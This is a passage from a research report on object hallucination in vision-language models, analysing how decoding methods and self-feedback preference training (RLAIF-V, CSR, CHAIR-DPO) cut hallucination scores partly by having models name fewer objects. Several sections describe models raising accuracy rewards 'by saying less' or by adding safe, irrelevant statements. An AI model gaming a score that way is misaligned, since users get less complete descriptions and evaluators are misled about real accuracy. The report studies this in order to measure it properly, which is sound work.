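| MiniGPT-v2 | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0 → 27.0 | 11.1 → 9.8 | 66.3 → 66.6 |

MiniGPT-v2's descriptions became more than a quarter shorter without losing coverage, so the words it dropped had added almost nothing correct. The older LLaVA-7B, by contrast, lost nearly eight points of coverage, and its error rate per object mentioned hardly changed. Fewer of its descriptions contained an error because it named fewer objects.

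Because the method only makes stopping easier, it shortens descriptions, so Yue and colleagues also compared it with two cruder ways of shortening them: keeping a fixed percentage of each description, and adding a length penalty during decoding. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, each of these either removed fewer hallucinations or reduced coverage more. The point at which each description stops therefore matters, as well as how much text is removed. Later researchers compared trained models against early stopping.

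In a second experiment, the researchers changed the training data and kept the standard loss. They scored each training caption by how strongly it discouraged stopping, dropped the highest-scoring fifth, and trained LLaVA-7B from scratch. Its descriptions shrank from 57.8 to 45.5 words and CHAIRi fell from 13.8 to 10.6 percent, while coverage fell from 64.8 to 58.9. Dropping the lowest-scoring fifth instead produced descriptions of 100.6 words, with a CHAIRi of 18.9 percent and a coverage of 68.6. Compared with the original 57.8 words, the text was nearly twice as long, but coverage rose by less than four points while CHAIRi rose by five. The average length of the training captions barely differed between these runs, so the models weren't just copying it. Single runs do vary, though, and removing a random fifth also lengthened the descriptions, to 68.9 words.

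### Comparing models at equal length

Later in 2024, Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, measured how closely errors follow length. They had twelve models describe 256 COCO photographs under 25 different instructions. Small changes in wording had large effects on length, and Gemini-Pro-Vision averaged 101 words under one instruction and 20 under another. For each model, they fitted a straight line to CHAIR against the average word count under each instruction. The correlation between length and CHAIRi ranged from 0.75 for Gemini-Pro-Vision to 0.99 for mPLUG-Owl2, and CHAIRi rose by between half a point and two points for every ten extra words.

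Their method, LeHaCE, uses the fitted lines to compare models at the same length $\ell$, in words. For two of the models the lines are

$$\text{InstructBLIP: } \text{CHAIR}_i=0.138\,\ell-0.41,\qquad \text{LLaVA: } \text{CHAIR}_i=0.054\,\ell+6.14$$

At 20 words, InstructBLIP has a hallucination rate of 2.4 percent and LLaVA has a rate of 7.2 percent. At 100 words, the rates are 13.4 and 11.5 percent. The two models' rates are equal at about 78 words, so either model could rank first on a benchmark, depending on how long a description the instruction produces. Wei and colleagues therefore report the slope, which is how fast the rate rises with length, as a separate score.

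The slope also gives a rough estimate of how often objects mentioned late in a description are wrong. If the number of object mentions grows in proportion to the number of words, the total number of errors is proportional to $\ell(a\ell+b)$, where $a$ is the slope and $b$ the intercept, and a mention added at length $\ell$ is wrong with probability $2a\ell+b$. For InstructBLIP at 100 words, this probability is 27 percent, twice its average rate. The estimate assumes that a long description is a short one with more text added, which is only approximately true.

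An instruction that makes a model write more usually also makes it name more objects. Wei and colleagues varied length and the number of objects together, so their conclusion that instructions affect hallucination only through length is too strong. Two models that both write 80-word descriptions may still name very different numbers of objects.

The same problem affects a check in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its method made LLaVA-1.5's captions slightly shorter, so the paper also counts wrong object mentions per 100 tokens and finds that this rate fell too. But if errors gather at the end, stopping earlier also lowers the rate per token. A 100-token description whose only two errors are in its last 30 tokens has a rate of 2, and cutting those tokens brings it to zero. Padding the text would also lower the rate. *HALC*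 (2024) instead plots CHAIRi against the number of objects generated, which filler words cannot improve, and reports that its own decoding method keeps the lowest rate as that number grows. However, the number of objects generated includes the wrong ones, so it does not measure how many of the objects in the image are described.

Han and colleagues plotted error rates on AMBER against response length before and after training each model on its own yes/no answers. They scaled length by the same factor for each base model and its trained version. Errors rose with length in both, but more slowly after training. The trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B made fewer errors at 80 percent of the maximum length than the base model did at 40 percent, so shorter text cannot explain the improvement. Mentioning fewer objects per word could explain part of it, since coverage fell from 63.1 to 59.7 percent.

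Coverage is the more direct check, and Yue and colleagues measured it. Amirloo and colleagues also reported recall in 2024, because a model can hallucinate less by being concise. They aligned one model, LLaVA-1.6, under a fixed data regime. Earlier papers had often changed the base model, training method and preference data all at once, so it was hard to tell which change caused an improvement.

### Error and coverage across six decoding methods

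The broadest test of this concern is *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, September 2026), which covers six methods that change how a model writes without retraining it. The researchers ran the methods on the 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. VCD and M3ID contrast the model's logits with those from a perturbed version to favour words that depend on the image. AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention to the image, while CEI and AFTER alter its internal activations. Some of the researchers had also developed CAAC and CEI. The team uses the term "risk suppression" for a fall in errors that comes from committing to less.

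The table gives their COCO results for two of the models.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT: CHAIRs | Coverage | Tokens | LLaVA-1.5: CHAIRs | Coverage | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 64.7 | 173.0 | 46.6 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| VCD | 42.6 | 69.9 | 170.6 | 53.8 | 80.0 | 102.0 |
| M3ID | 40.8 | 65.2 | 189.6 | 56.2 | 82.2 | 94.4 |
| CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8 | 151.7 | 38.2 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 64.5 | 140.3 | 31.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
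| AGLA | 29.6 | 59.4 | 173.2 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 101.3 |
| AFTER | 25.8 | 62.9 | 216.3 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 96.6 |

On LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between CHAIRs and coverage is 0.73. On AMBER, the correlation between Hal and Cover is 0.70. Fazli and colleagues call these correlations strong, but each is based on seven points and would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Without VCD, which increased both errors and coverage, the LLaVA-NeXT correlation drops to about 0.47. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP provide better evidence on COCO, with correlations of about 0.90 and 0.79, calculated from the paper's tables. For InstructBLIP on AMBER, however, the correlation is only about 0.2, although Fazli and colleagues say the trade-off holds there too.

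The exceptions also weaken the claim that no method on LLaVA-NeXT reduced errors while naming more of what was there. CAAC did both on COCO, though it raised coverage by only a tenth of a point, and CEI reduced errors with almost no loss of coverage. The main text credits both methods with preserving recall, but the appendix says that on LLaVA-1.5 they lower error rates entirely through risk suppression. They lost 5 and 11 points of coverage on that model. Whether a method improves accuracy or only makes the model more cautious can evidently depend on the model. The appendix acknowledges AFTER as another exception. On AMBER, it reduced LLaVA-1.5's Hal from 31.3 to 30.3 percent and raised Cover from 48.7 to 51.4.

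Description length is a poor guide to coverage or error rate. On LLaVA-NeXT, CEI shortened descriptions by a fifth without reducing coverage, while AGLA lowered coverage by five points without changing their length. AFTER made descriptions 25 percent longer, but they named fewer of the objects present. On COCO, LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions were about twice as long as LLaVA-1.5's, yet fewer of them contained an error, and their coverage was 15 points lower. On AMBER, LLaVA-NeXT had higher coverage and a higher error rate than LLaVA-1.5. On both datasets, the model with higher coverage also had the higher error rate.

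Fazli and colleagues also tested whether fewer hallucinations meant better overall vision. They used MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions on perception, reasoning, science and mathematics that a model should not be able to answer without the image. No method raised the overall score on more than one of the three models, and only two of the 18 combinations of method and model gained more than a point in fine-grained perception. Other effects were mixed. For example, AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points but lowered its science score by 10.4. These results are weak evidence either way, because the unmodified models scored 32 to 34 percent where guessing would give 25, and with 250 questions per category, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure whether a model leaves things out of a description.

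The paper lists several limits. Its experiments covered only 7B models and used each method's default settings without tuning them for new models. Its hallucination benchmarks concentrate on objects, so the pattern may not extend to attributes or relations. The experiments excluded preference training, and "risk suppression" is the paper's name for a pattern in the scores, since the study did not measure what happens inside the models. According to the setup notes, the unmodified models used greedy decoding, while AGLA's code sampled by default on some models, so part of AGLA's apparent effect may come from sampling.

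It is unclear how far the link between length and error holds in current models. Fazli and colleagues' paper and *Dynamic Alignment Compensation* were both published in 2026, but the models in these experiments date from 2023 and January 2024. Lu and colleagues tested a somewhat newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and found a wrong object in 44.4 percent of its descriptions before training, but they did not break that figure down by length or position.

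## How self-feedback can reward saying less

A judge that only counts errors will give a perfect score to a description that makes no claims. RLAIF-V, the method of Yu and colleagues, scores descriptions by counting errors. CSR uses a different formula, and its effect on how much a model describes is less obvious. Both methods then train with DPO, which can by itself change the length of a model's responses.

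### Counting rejected claims

RLAIF-V starts by sampling several descriptions of one image with the same prompt and decoding settings but different random seeds, so the candidates share a style and differ mainly in content. A small language model, instructed to skip subjective statements, then splits each candidate into atomic claims, which are sentences that each state a single fact.

The small model also rewrites every claim as a yes/no question, so that "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The judge receives the image and the question, and computes a probability for "yes" and one for "no". It rejects the claim if "no" is more probable. With $n_{\text{rej}}(y)$ as the number of rejected claims in response $y$, the score is

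$$S(y)=-\,n_{\text{rej}}(y)$$

Candidates with equal scores can't form a preference pair.

Take a photograph of a woman with a red umbrella at a bus stop. A dog sits beside her, and a bicycle, half hidden, leans on the shelter. Suppose the model writes these three descriptions:

- **Full:** "A woman with a red umbrella waits at a bus stop. A dog sits beside her, a bicycle leans on the shelter, and there is a handbag on the bench."
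- **Corrected:** the same text without the handbag, which isn't in the photograph.
- **Brief:** "A woman waits at a bus stop."

Suppose also that the judge rejects the handbag, and wrongly rejects the bicycle because so little of it is visible.

| Description | True claims | False claims | Rejected claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Corrected | 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Brief | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

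The brief description scores highest. A pair that ranks "Corrected" above "Full" trains the model to drop an invented object, which is the purpose of the method. A pair that ranks "Brief" above "Corrected" trains it to drop the umbrella, the dog and the bicycle, which are all in the image. Both pairs have a score difference of one point. If the judge had recognised the bicycle, "Corrected" and "Brief" would have tied at zero and formed no pair, so the extra true details would have added nothing to the score.

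### Why deletion raises the score

Let $q_i$ be the probability that the judge rejects claim $i$. For a description with $m$ claims, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=-\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i$$

Deleting claim $i$ raises the expected score by $q_i$, even if the judge's mistakes are related to one another, because expectations add. A correct claim that the judge is certain to accept has $q_i=0$ and doesn't change the expected score, while every other claim lowers it. The maximum expected score is therefore zero, which an empty response achieves.

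Even with a perfect judge, the incentive to say less would remain. The judge would reject only false claims, but mentioning a dog to which the model assigns 90 percent probability would still lower the expected score by a tenth of a point. This score never rewards naming an uncertain object, whereas F1 can.

Training only compares descriptions that the model samples, and a model asked for a detailed description rarely writes nothing, so training doesn't lead straight to empty responses. But the incentive to say less also affects ordinary samples. Suppose one candidate makes ten claims and another makes six, and the judge rejects each claim independently with a probability of 10 percent. The candidate with six claims scores higher in 45 percent of cases, the one with ten in 21 percent, and the rest are ties. Once ties are discarded, the shorter candidate is preferred 68 percent of the time,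 even though the two are equally accurate per claim.

An alternative is to score the share of claims that the judge rejects. Removing the umbrella's colour from the full description would then worsen its score, because two rejected claims out of six is a higher share than two out of seven. In the example with ten and six claims, the shorter candidate would win only 54 percent of the untied pairs.

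Yu and colleagues tried scoring pairs by share and found that it worked less well than scoring them by count. The model trained on share-scored pairs invented an object in 27.1 percent of its descriptions, compared with 13.3 percent when pairs were scored by count. Human evaluators also agreed with fewer of the share-scored pairs, 83.3 percent compared with 96.7. But the hallucination test doesn't register missing objects, so some of counting's advantage may come from leaving objects out. The evaluators' agreement doesn't rule this out, because they counted as agreeing whenever they found the preferred response at least as good as the other, and someone asked about accuracy could say that of a brief, correct description.

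As with unit-level precision, a model can raise a score based on the share of correct statements by adding safe ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports this in text-only models. A model trained with a reward for factuality alone won only 43.5 percent of comparisons with its base model, partly because some of its facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for detail increased both precision and the amount of detail, but the win rate fell to 36.9 percent because the model added general statements that were true but irrelevant.

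The most direct test of a reward for accuracy alone comes from video captioning. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained copies of one model with reinforcement learning, changing only the reward. Rewarding the precision of the claims raised precision on the DREAM-1K benchmark from 31.4 to 43.1 percent but lowered recall from 38.8 to 34.6 percent. Rewarding recall instead raised both, precision to 36.4 percent and recall to 39.9 percent. But on a second benchmark, VCapsBench, the model trained for precision slightly increased its coverage, from 77.5 to 77.8 percent.

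A judge that gives one overall score instead of counting errors can still favour captions that leave things out. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trained models to caption images, found that this kind of score led to much shorter captions, and that models could raise their scores "by saying less". Without a reference caption, training on such a score also made the model worse at naming objects, counting them and giving their colours.

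### Equal length with fewer objects

Yu and colleagues recognised that their pairs could have a length bias. Before training, they dropped pairs in which the preferred response was too short, until preferred and dispreferred responses differed by less than one word on average. Removing only these pairs closed the gap, which implies that the preferred responses had been shorter on average before the filter.

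The filter works on an average, so any single pair can still be far from equal. It also equalises words rather than objects, as in these two 16-word descriptions:

- "A woman waits at a bus stop with a dog, a bicycle and a red umbrella."
- "A woman waits at a bus stop, and the quiet scene has a calm, pleasant feel."

The splitter should ignore most of the second half of the calm scene because it is opinion, so those words add length but the judge never checks them. The other description names three more objects, and the judge could reject any of them. A model trained on such pairs could keep its descriptions long by describing atmosphere instead of objects. It could also repeat objects that the judge has already accepted, which would add length with little risk of rejection.

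The released RLAIF-V model behaves largely as this reasoning predicts. In Lee's tests on COCO, its descriptions were slightly longer than those of LLaVA-1.5-7B (an average of 93.4 words, compared with 89.7) but named fewer kinds of object (2.2, compared with 3.2). The filter seems to have preserved length but not content. This doesn't prove that the scoring rule caused the loss, and Lee makes no causal claim about training. A proper test would train the same model on pairs matched for the number of correct objects. Lee suggests using pairs with similar recall but did not try them.

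The other three models in that study are only weak evidence about the cause. CHAIR-DPO, whose reward comes from a metric that counts wrong objects, named 2.1 kinds of object per description. HA-DPO named 2.8. Its dispreferred responses contain inserted hallucinations, so its preferred responses were not preferred for leaving out true details. That would explain why it lost the fewest objects, but its hallucination rate also fell the least, so it may have changed less than the others.

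The general problem is known from text-only models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward for one bias, such as length, can shift training pressure to another feature. If developers hold word count fixed in image descriptions, training could instead affect the number of objects mentioned. No study covered in this report has tested whether this happens.

### Adding up sentence scores

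CSR, the method of Zhou and colleagues, scores a description while the model is writing it. The model proposes several possible next sentences, and the method scores each one. It keeps the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sentences, continues from them, and repeats the process until the descriptions end. For a sentence $s$ with tokens $r_1,\dots,r_N$, the scores are

$$R_T(s)=\prod_{o=1}^{N}P(r_o\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_{o-1}),\qquad R_I(s)=\max\big(100\cos(\mathcal{F}_I,\mathcal{F}_T(s)),\,0\big)$$

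$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s),\qquad R(y)=\sum_i R(s_i)$$

$R_T$ is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. $R_I$ measures how well the sentence matches the image according to CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors. $\mathcal{F}_I$ is the image vector and $\mathcal{F}_T(s)$ is the sentence vector. Their cosine is higher when they point in similar directions. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two scores. A description's total score is the sum of its sentences' scores.

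The probability term favours short sentences, because each added token multiplies it by a number no greater than one. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token sentence scores 0.35 and a 20-token sentence scores 0.12. The term also favours predictable wording. If every token has a probability of 0.7, the 10-token sentence scores only 0.03. Surprising objects are less predictable than familiar ones, so this term could make the model less likely to name them, even when they are plainly visible.

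The sum instead favors longer descriptions. Neither term can be negative, so adding a sentence never lowers the total and usually raises it. A description can score well with many short, predictable sentences that match the image. The formula doesn't count objects, so a model could get a high total by describing the same bus four times.

The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether descriptions get longer or shorter. After three rounds of CSR, the average length of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions fell from 89 to 83 (apparently measured in words), while the 13B version's average rose from 90 to 108.

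It is also unclear how much each term affected the reward. Zhou and colleagues weight the image score at 0.9 and the probability at 0.1. On the scale in their formula, a cosine of 0.25 would add 22.5 to a sentence's reward, while the probability could add at most 0.1 and so would have almost no influence.

Two results in the paper don't fit that scale. The preferred responses had average rewards of about 0.5, which a single sentence could have only if its cosine with the image were below 0.006, meaning almost no match. The 7B model also averaged 72.4 across the benchmarks with both terms and 67.5 with the image score alone, but removing a term that contributed less than half a percent of the reward should hardly have changed the result. The two scores were probably closer in scale than the printed formula implies, in which case the preference for short, predictable sentences would matter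 in practice.

Whatever the scale, giving the image score more weight reduced hallucination. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that included an invented object from 40.8 to 21.0 percent. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the model making better use of the image, but they don't report coverage at the different weights. CLIP compares each sentence with the whole picture, so a sentence about the main subject may score higher than one about a small object at the edge. If so, the image score would also discourage some true details.

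One of their examples shows this pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B described a photograph of a city bus and mentioned a building, several cars, three people and a traffic light. After CSR, the model added the text of the destination sign, "Artesia", but used another sentence to describe how large and noticeable the bus was, and the only other object it named was one car. The new description is more precise about the bus but covers much less of the street. Lee's averages for the CSR model are consistent with this, at 75.1 words and 2.2 kinds of object per description.

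Zhou and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, including an image score makes a model's responses more accurate. Because the proof represents each response as a single vector with a single score, it supports using the image score in some form but does not address how many sentences the model writes or how much of the scene they describe.

### How DPO affects length

Both methods use their pairs for DPO, which is better known for making responses longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that DPO strongly exploited length in text-only models, and they reduced the effect by adding a penalty. Longer answers can also make DPO look more successful than it is. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), DPO raised a 7B text model's win rate by 4.7 points on a standard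 benchmark, but by 3.2 points on a version that controls for length.

The usual explanation starts from the direction in which DPO moves the model's weights:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\;\propto\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response has more terms. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that this can make DPO over- or underestimate a response's reward. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the update encourages longer output if the preferred responses are systematically longer, as they often are in text-only data.

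*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that training on shorter preferred responses doesn't necessarily make a model write shorter ones. DPO makes the longer, dispreferred response less likely, but the probability it removes may go to other responses instead of the shorter one.

*AdaDPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance in DPO, which lowers the probability of dispreferred responses much faster than it raises that of preferred ones. As a result, a model mainly learns which answers to avoid. When describing an image, it could learn to leave out the sentence about cars on the beach without learning to write a correct one in its place, though these papers did not test this on image descriptions.

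The mathematical case for the imbalance is weaker than it looks. If the preferred response is the more probable one, the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the dispreferred response, by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states the inequality for log-probabilities, but the loss is equally sensitive to both log-probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, not the probabilities directly, and both log-probabilities have the same coefficient in the update above. Any imbalance must come from how the weights affect the two responses, which depends on the model and the data.

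Yu and colleagues describe a bias towards shorter responses, which seems to contradict the findings on text-only models. But they are discussing a different use of DPO. After training, they use the model as a judge of finished responses, with the reward

$$r(y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. They sample many responses to one prompt and return the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N selection.

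The sum can favour short responses when the reference model generates them. The expected log ratio at every token is then zero or negative, because the reference model tends to choose tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so each further token lowers the reward on average. If the average is −0.01 per token and $\beta$ is left out, a 60-token response gets −0.6 and a 90-token response gets −0.9, although neither is better per token. When the trained model generates the responses, the sign is reversed and the sum tends to favour longer ones.

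Yu and colleagues remove the effect by dividing the reward by $T$. They tested this by having the trained 12B model choose the best of 64 responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B. On average, the chosen responses were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples without the division and 3.9 words longer with it. The division corrects the selection of finished responses but doesn't change the training pairs. Like the filter on those pairs, it corrects for length rather than for the number of objects.

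The best current account is that DPO teaches a model whatever most easily separates preferred responses from the rest, with no fixed bias toward long or short ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured how well length identifies the preferred response in pairs of text responses from a stronger and a weaker model. With two Qwen3 models, the preferred response was longer in 82 percent of pairs, by a median of about 510 characters. With OLMo 2 models, it was longer in fewer than half. Yet training on one of the OLMo 2 sets gave poor results, which the paper explains by differences in style. Removing the difference in length is evidently not enough to make a model learn from quality.

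DPO can also increase coverage. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of its own descriptions, judged by Qwen3.6-27B. They report the harmonic mean of precision and coverage on COCO photographs, using an expanded list of objects. DPO raised this score from 64.2 to 70.0. The untrained model's coverage was 50.5 percent, and a score of 70.0 requires coverage of nearly 54 percent even with perfect precision, so the trained model must have named more of the objects present. In the same comparison, reinforcement learning methods that assign one score to a whole response scored only between 33.3 and 51.4. The judge was larger than the model being trained, so the experiment does not show whether a model's own judgments would produce pairs as good.

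## Comparing models at equal object coverage

A trained model may hallucinate less because it names fewer objects. To measure how much of the improvement this could explain, Lee ended the base model's descriptions earlier, until its object coverage matched the trained model's. If the two models then have the same hallucination rate, the trained model's improvement over the base model's full descriptions is not evidence of better recognition.

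### Four models with one base

Of the four models derived from LLaVA-1.5-7B, only CSR scored its own output (with corrections from CLIP), so only its results are direct evidence about self-alignment. RLAIF-V learned from LLaVA-NeXT, a model nearly five times its size. Judging by the repository's name, Lee appears to have used the CSR model from the second of three rounds.

For CHAIR-DPO, Compagnoni and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from the model, ran an object detector on the image, and preferred the answer with the lower CHAIRi. They dropped pairs with equal scores, which removed almost 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs. Because they preferred the lower CHAIRi, an answer that names only one object, correctly, beats an answer that names ten correctly and one wrongly.

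Compagnoni and colleagues themselves noticed that reducing hallucinations also lowered object coverage. They trained versions with different values of $\beta$, the constant that keeps a model close to its reference. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced the AMBER CHAIR from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, but also reduced Cover from 48.7 to 46.6, compared with 51.7 before training. In one of their examples, a photograph of a woman painting a wall, the base model invented two more people and a chair. CHAIR-DPO removed them and added the woman's glasses, which the base model had missed, but it also dropped a couch that the researchers had not marked as an error.

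HA-DPO is the oldest of the four. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, had models describe 2,000 densely annotated photographs, then gave GPT-4 the descriptions and annotations and asked it to correct any errors. GPT-4 also rewrote both the faulty and the corrected versions in its own style. Without this step, the model being trained learned their difference in style and eventually kept repeating the same word. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models made the errors in the faulty versions themselves, although Lee describes those errors as inserted. The method's effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B was small even in their own test, where the share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 36.7 to 34.0 percent.

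The table gives Lee's scores on 500 COCO photographs.

| Model | CHAIRi | Distinct-object rate | Coverage | F1 | Words | Kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 26.4% | 80.5% | 76.9% | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 7.4% | 68.4% | 78.7% | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 7.3% | 65.1% | 76.5% | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 11.4% | 66.0% | 75.7% | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 21.5% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 83.5 | 2.8 |

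Every trained model beats the base model on both hallucination rates, but none clearly beats it on F1. RLAIF-V comes closest, with an F1 score 1.8 points higher than the base model's (95 percent interval −0.01 to 4.0). On a second set of 500 COCO photographs, RLAIF-V's F1 rose by only 0.5 points, and CSR's fell by 2.0 points, with an interval that excludes zero (−3.9 to −0.2).

Lee's selection partly explains why all four models lost coverage. A fifth model, POVID, passed the same technical checks, but Lee left it out of the main comparison because its coverage didn't fall and its CHAIRi improved by only 0.7 points. POVID invented at least one object in 58.0 percent of its descriptions, compared with 47.2 percent for the base model. The study is therefore about models that hallucinate less and cover fewer objects, and it doesn't show how common they are among preference-trained models.

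### One run for the whole stopping curve

A bias is a constant added to the base model's EOS logit. Each bias produces one coverage and one hallucination rate, and these points form the stopping curve. Under greedy decoding, a single run is enough to compute the curve, which avoids the slow process of generating every description again for each bias.

Suppose that after the third sentence of a description, EOS has a log-probability of −4.0 and the most probable other token has −0.1. Adding a bias of 3.9 or more to EOS would end the description there. After the fourth sentence the two values are −1.5 and −0.5, so a bias of 1.0 is enough. If EOS is much less likely everywhere else, a model with a bias of 2 continues past the third sentence and stops after the fourth. Its text up to that point is identical to the original, because even with the bias EOS was never the most probable token at an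 earlier step, and the bias doesn't change the order of the other tokens. The gaps recorded during an ordinary run are therefore enough to calculate where any positive bias would have ended the text. Lee also generated descriptions of 16 photographs at five different biases, and all of them matched the calculated cuts.

Let $\pi_0$ be the base model and $\pi$ a trained one, with $H$ for the hallucination rate and $R$ for coverage. $S_0(r)$ is the base model's hallucination rate when the bias brings its coverage to $r$. Lee defines

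$$\Delta_{\text{raw}}=H(\pi_0)-H(\pi),\qquad \Delta_S=S_0(R(\pi))-H(\pi),\qquad s=1-\frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

The raw gain $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ is the improvement that developers usually report. The stopping-controlled gain $\Delta_S$ is the part that remains at equal coverage, and the stopping share $s$ is the fraction of the raw gain that the base model reproduces by stopping earlier.

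RLAIF-V lowers CHAIRi from 14.39 to 3.39 percent, a raw gain of 11.00 points, at 68.4 percent object coverage. When the base model stops early enough to have about the same coverage, its CHAIRi is roughly 7.65 percent, still 4.26 points higher than RLAIF-V's. The stopping share, the fraction of the raw gain that early stopping alone achieves, is therefore $1-4.26/11.00$, or 61 percent.

A bias chosen to match coverage on one set of photographs would partly fit the quirks of that set, so Lee chose the bias on a random half of the photographs and measured the gain on the other half. Lee then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure for five random splits.

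### What remains at equal coverage

The gains below are in CHAIRi points on COCO and CHAIR points on AMBER, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. COCO 1 is the set in the previous table, and COCO 2 is the second set of 500 photographs.

| Model | Benchmark | Raw gain | Gain at equal coverage | Stopping share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | COCO 1 | 11.00 | 4.26 [2.62, 6.08] | 61% |
| | COCO 2 | 11.86 | 4.99 [3.53, 6.43] | 58% |
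| | AMBER | 4.46 | 3.58 [2.57, 4.57] | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | COCO 1 | 10.49 | 2.39 [0.97, 4.13] | 77% |
| | COCO 2 | 11.84 | 4.61 [3.10, 6.11] | 61% |
| | AMBER | 4.39 | 1.56 [0.92, 2.30] | 64% |
| CSR | COCO 1 | 8.90 | 1.28 [−0.03, 2.75] | 86% |
| | COCO 2 | 9.62 | 2.46 [1.10, 3.58] | 74% |
| | AMBER | 3.09 | −0.10 [−0.70, 0.55] | 103% |
| HA-DPO | COCO 1 | 2.32 | −1.49 [−4.40, 1.30] | 164% |
| | COCO 2 | 4.18 | 1.09 [−0.39, 3.06] | 74% |
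| | AMBER | 0.89 | −0.14 [−1.04, 0.68] | 115% |

On COCO, stopping the base model earlier reproduces more than half of the gain for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, but the exact shares are uncertain. On the first set, the intervals run from 48 to 74 percent for RLAIF-V, from 63 to 90 for CHAIR-DPO and from 72 to 100 for CSR. A share above 100 percent means the base model, stopped early, did better than the trained one. HA-DPO's share of 164 percent means very little, because it is calculated by dividing by a raw gain so small that the interval runs from −432 to 897 percent. It is safer to conclude that HA-DPO has no measurable gain left at equal coverage on any of the three sets.

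RLAIF-V is the clearest exception to the pattern, at 20 percent on AMBER (interval 6 to 37). Its Cover fell by only 1.8 points there, so the base model has to stop only slightly earlier to match it. Doing so lowers the base model's CHAIR from 7.5 to 6.6 percent, while RLAIF-V reaches 3.0 percent. Most of RLAIF-V's improvement on that benchmark did not come at the expense of listed objects, so preference training can do more than make models say less.

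Models with similar raw gains can differ at equal coverage. RLAIF-V's raw gain on the first COCO set was only 0.5 points larger than CHAIR-DPO's, which is within the margin of error, but at equal coverage its lead was 1.9 points (interval 0.3 to 3.4). CSR, the self-rewarding model, kept the least gain of the three. Self-feedback may not be the reason, because the methods also differ in their images, prompts, scoring rules and training settings. Yu and colleagues' OmniLMM would make a better comparison because it learned from its own ratings under the same scoring rule as RLAIF-V, but Lee did not test it.

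Repetition may also make the trained models' CHAIRi scores look slightly better than they should, because CHAIRi counts every repeated mention of an object. At equal coverage on the first COCO set, CSR made 6.2 object mentions per description and the stopped base model made 4.3. CSR did no better than the base model on the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, at 21.0 percent compared with 20.0. RLAIF-V still did much better by this measure, at 14.8 percent compared with 22.4. But the trained models' descriptions were longer, which gave them more chances to make an error, so neither measure establishes how much CSR gained.

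The untrained model can do better than the stopping curve. When Lee asked it to describe the images briefly, its CHAIR on AMBER was 6.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent on the curve at the same coverage, a significant difference. The brief descriptions covered more objects than any of the trained models' descriptions, so they can't replace the curve in the comparison. But they show that a model can beat the curve without recognizing objects better, since changing the prompt was enough here.

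### Why matching length gives a different answer

The trained models look much better when they are compared with the base model at equal length instead of equal coverage. Lee used the EOS bias to match the base model's average length to that of each trained model, and this reproduced only 0 to 24 percent of the gain across all four models on both COCO 1 and AMBER.

The trained models keep their descriptions long while naming fewer kinds of object, so matching their length hardly changes the base model's descriptions. CSR averages 75 words on COCO, and cutting the base model's descriptions from 90 words to 75 leaves most of their objects in place, including the doubtful ones. Matching CSR's coverage requires cutting them to about 49 words. RLAIF-V writes slightly more than the base model, so there is nothing to cut and its share is zero by definition. At equal coverage, the trained models'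 descriptions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the base model's.

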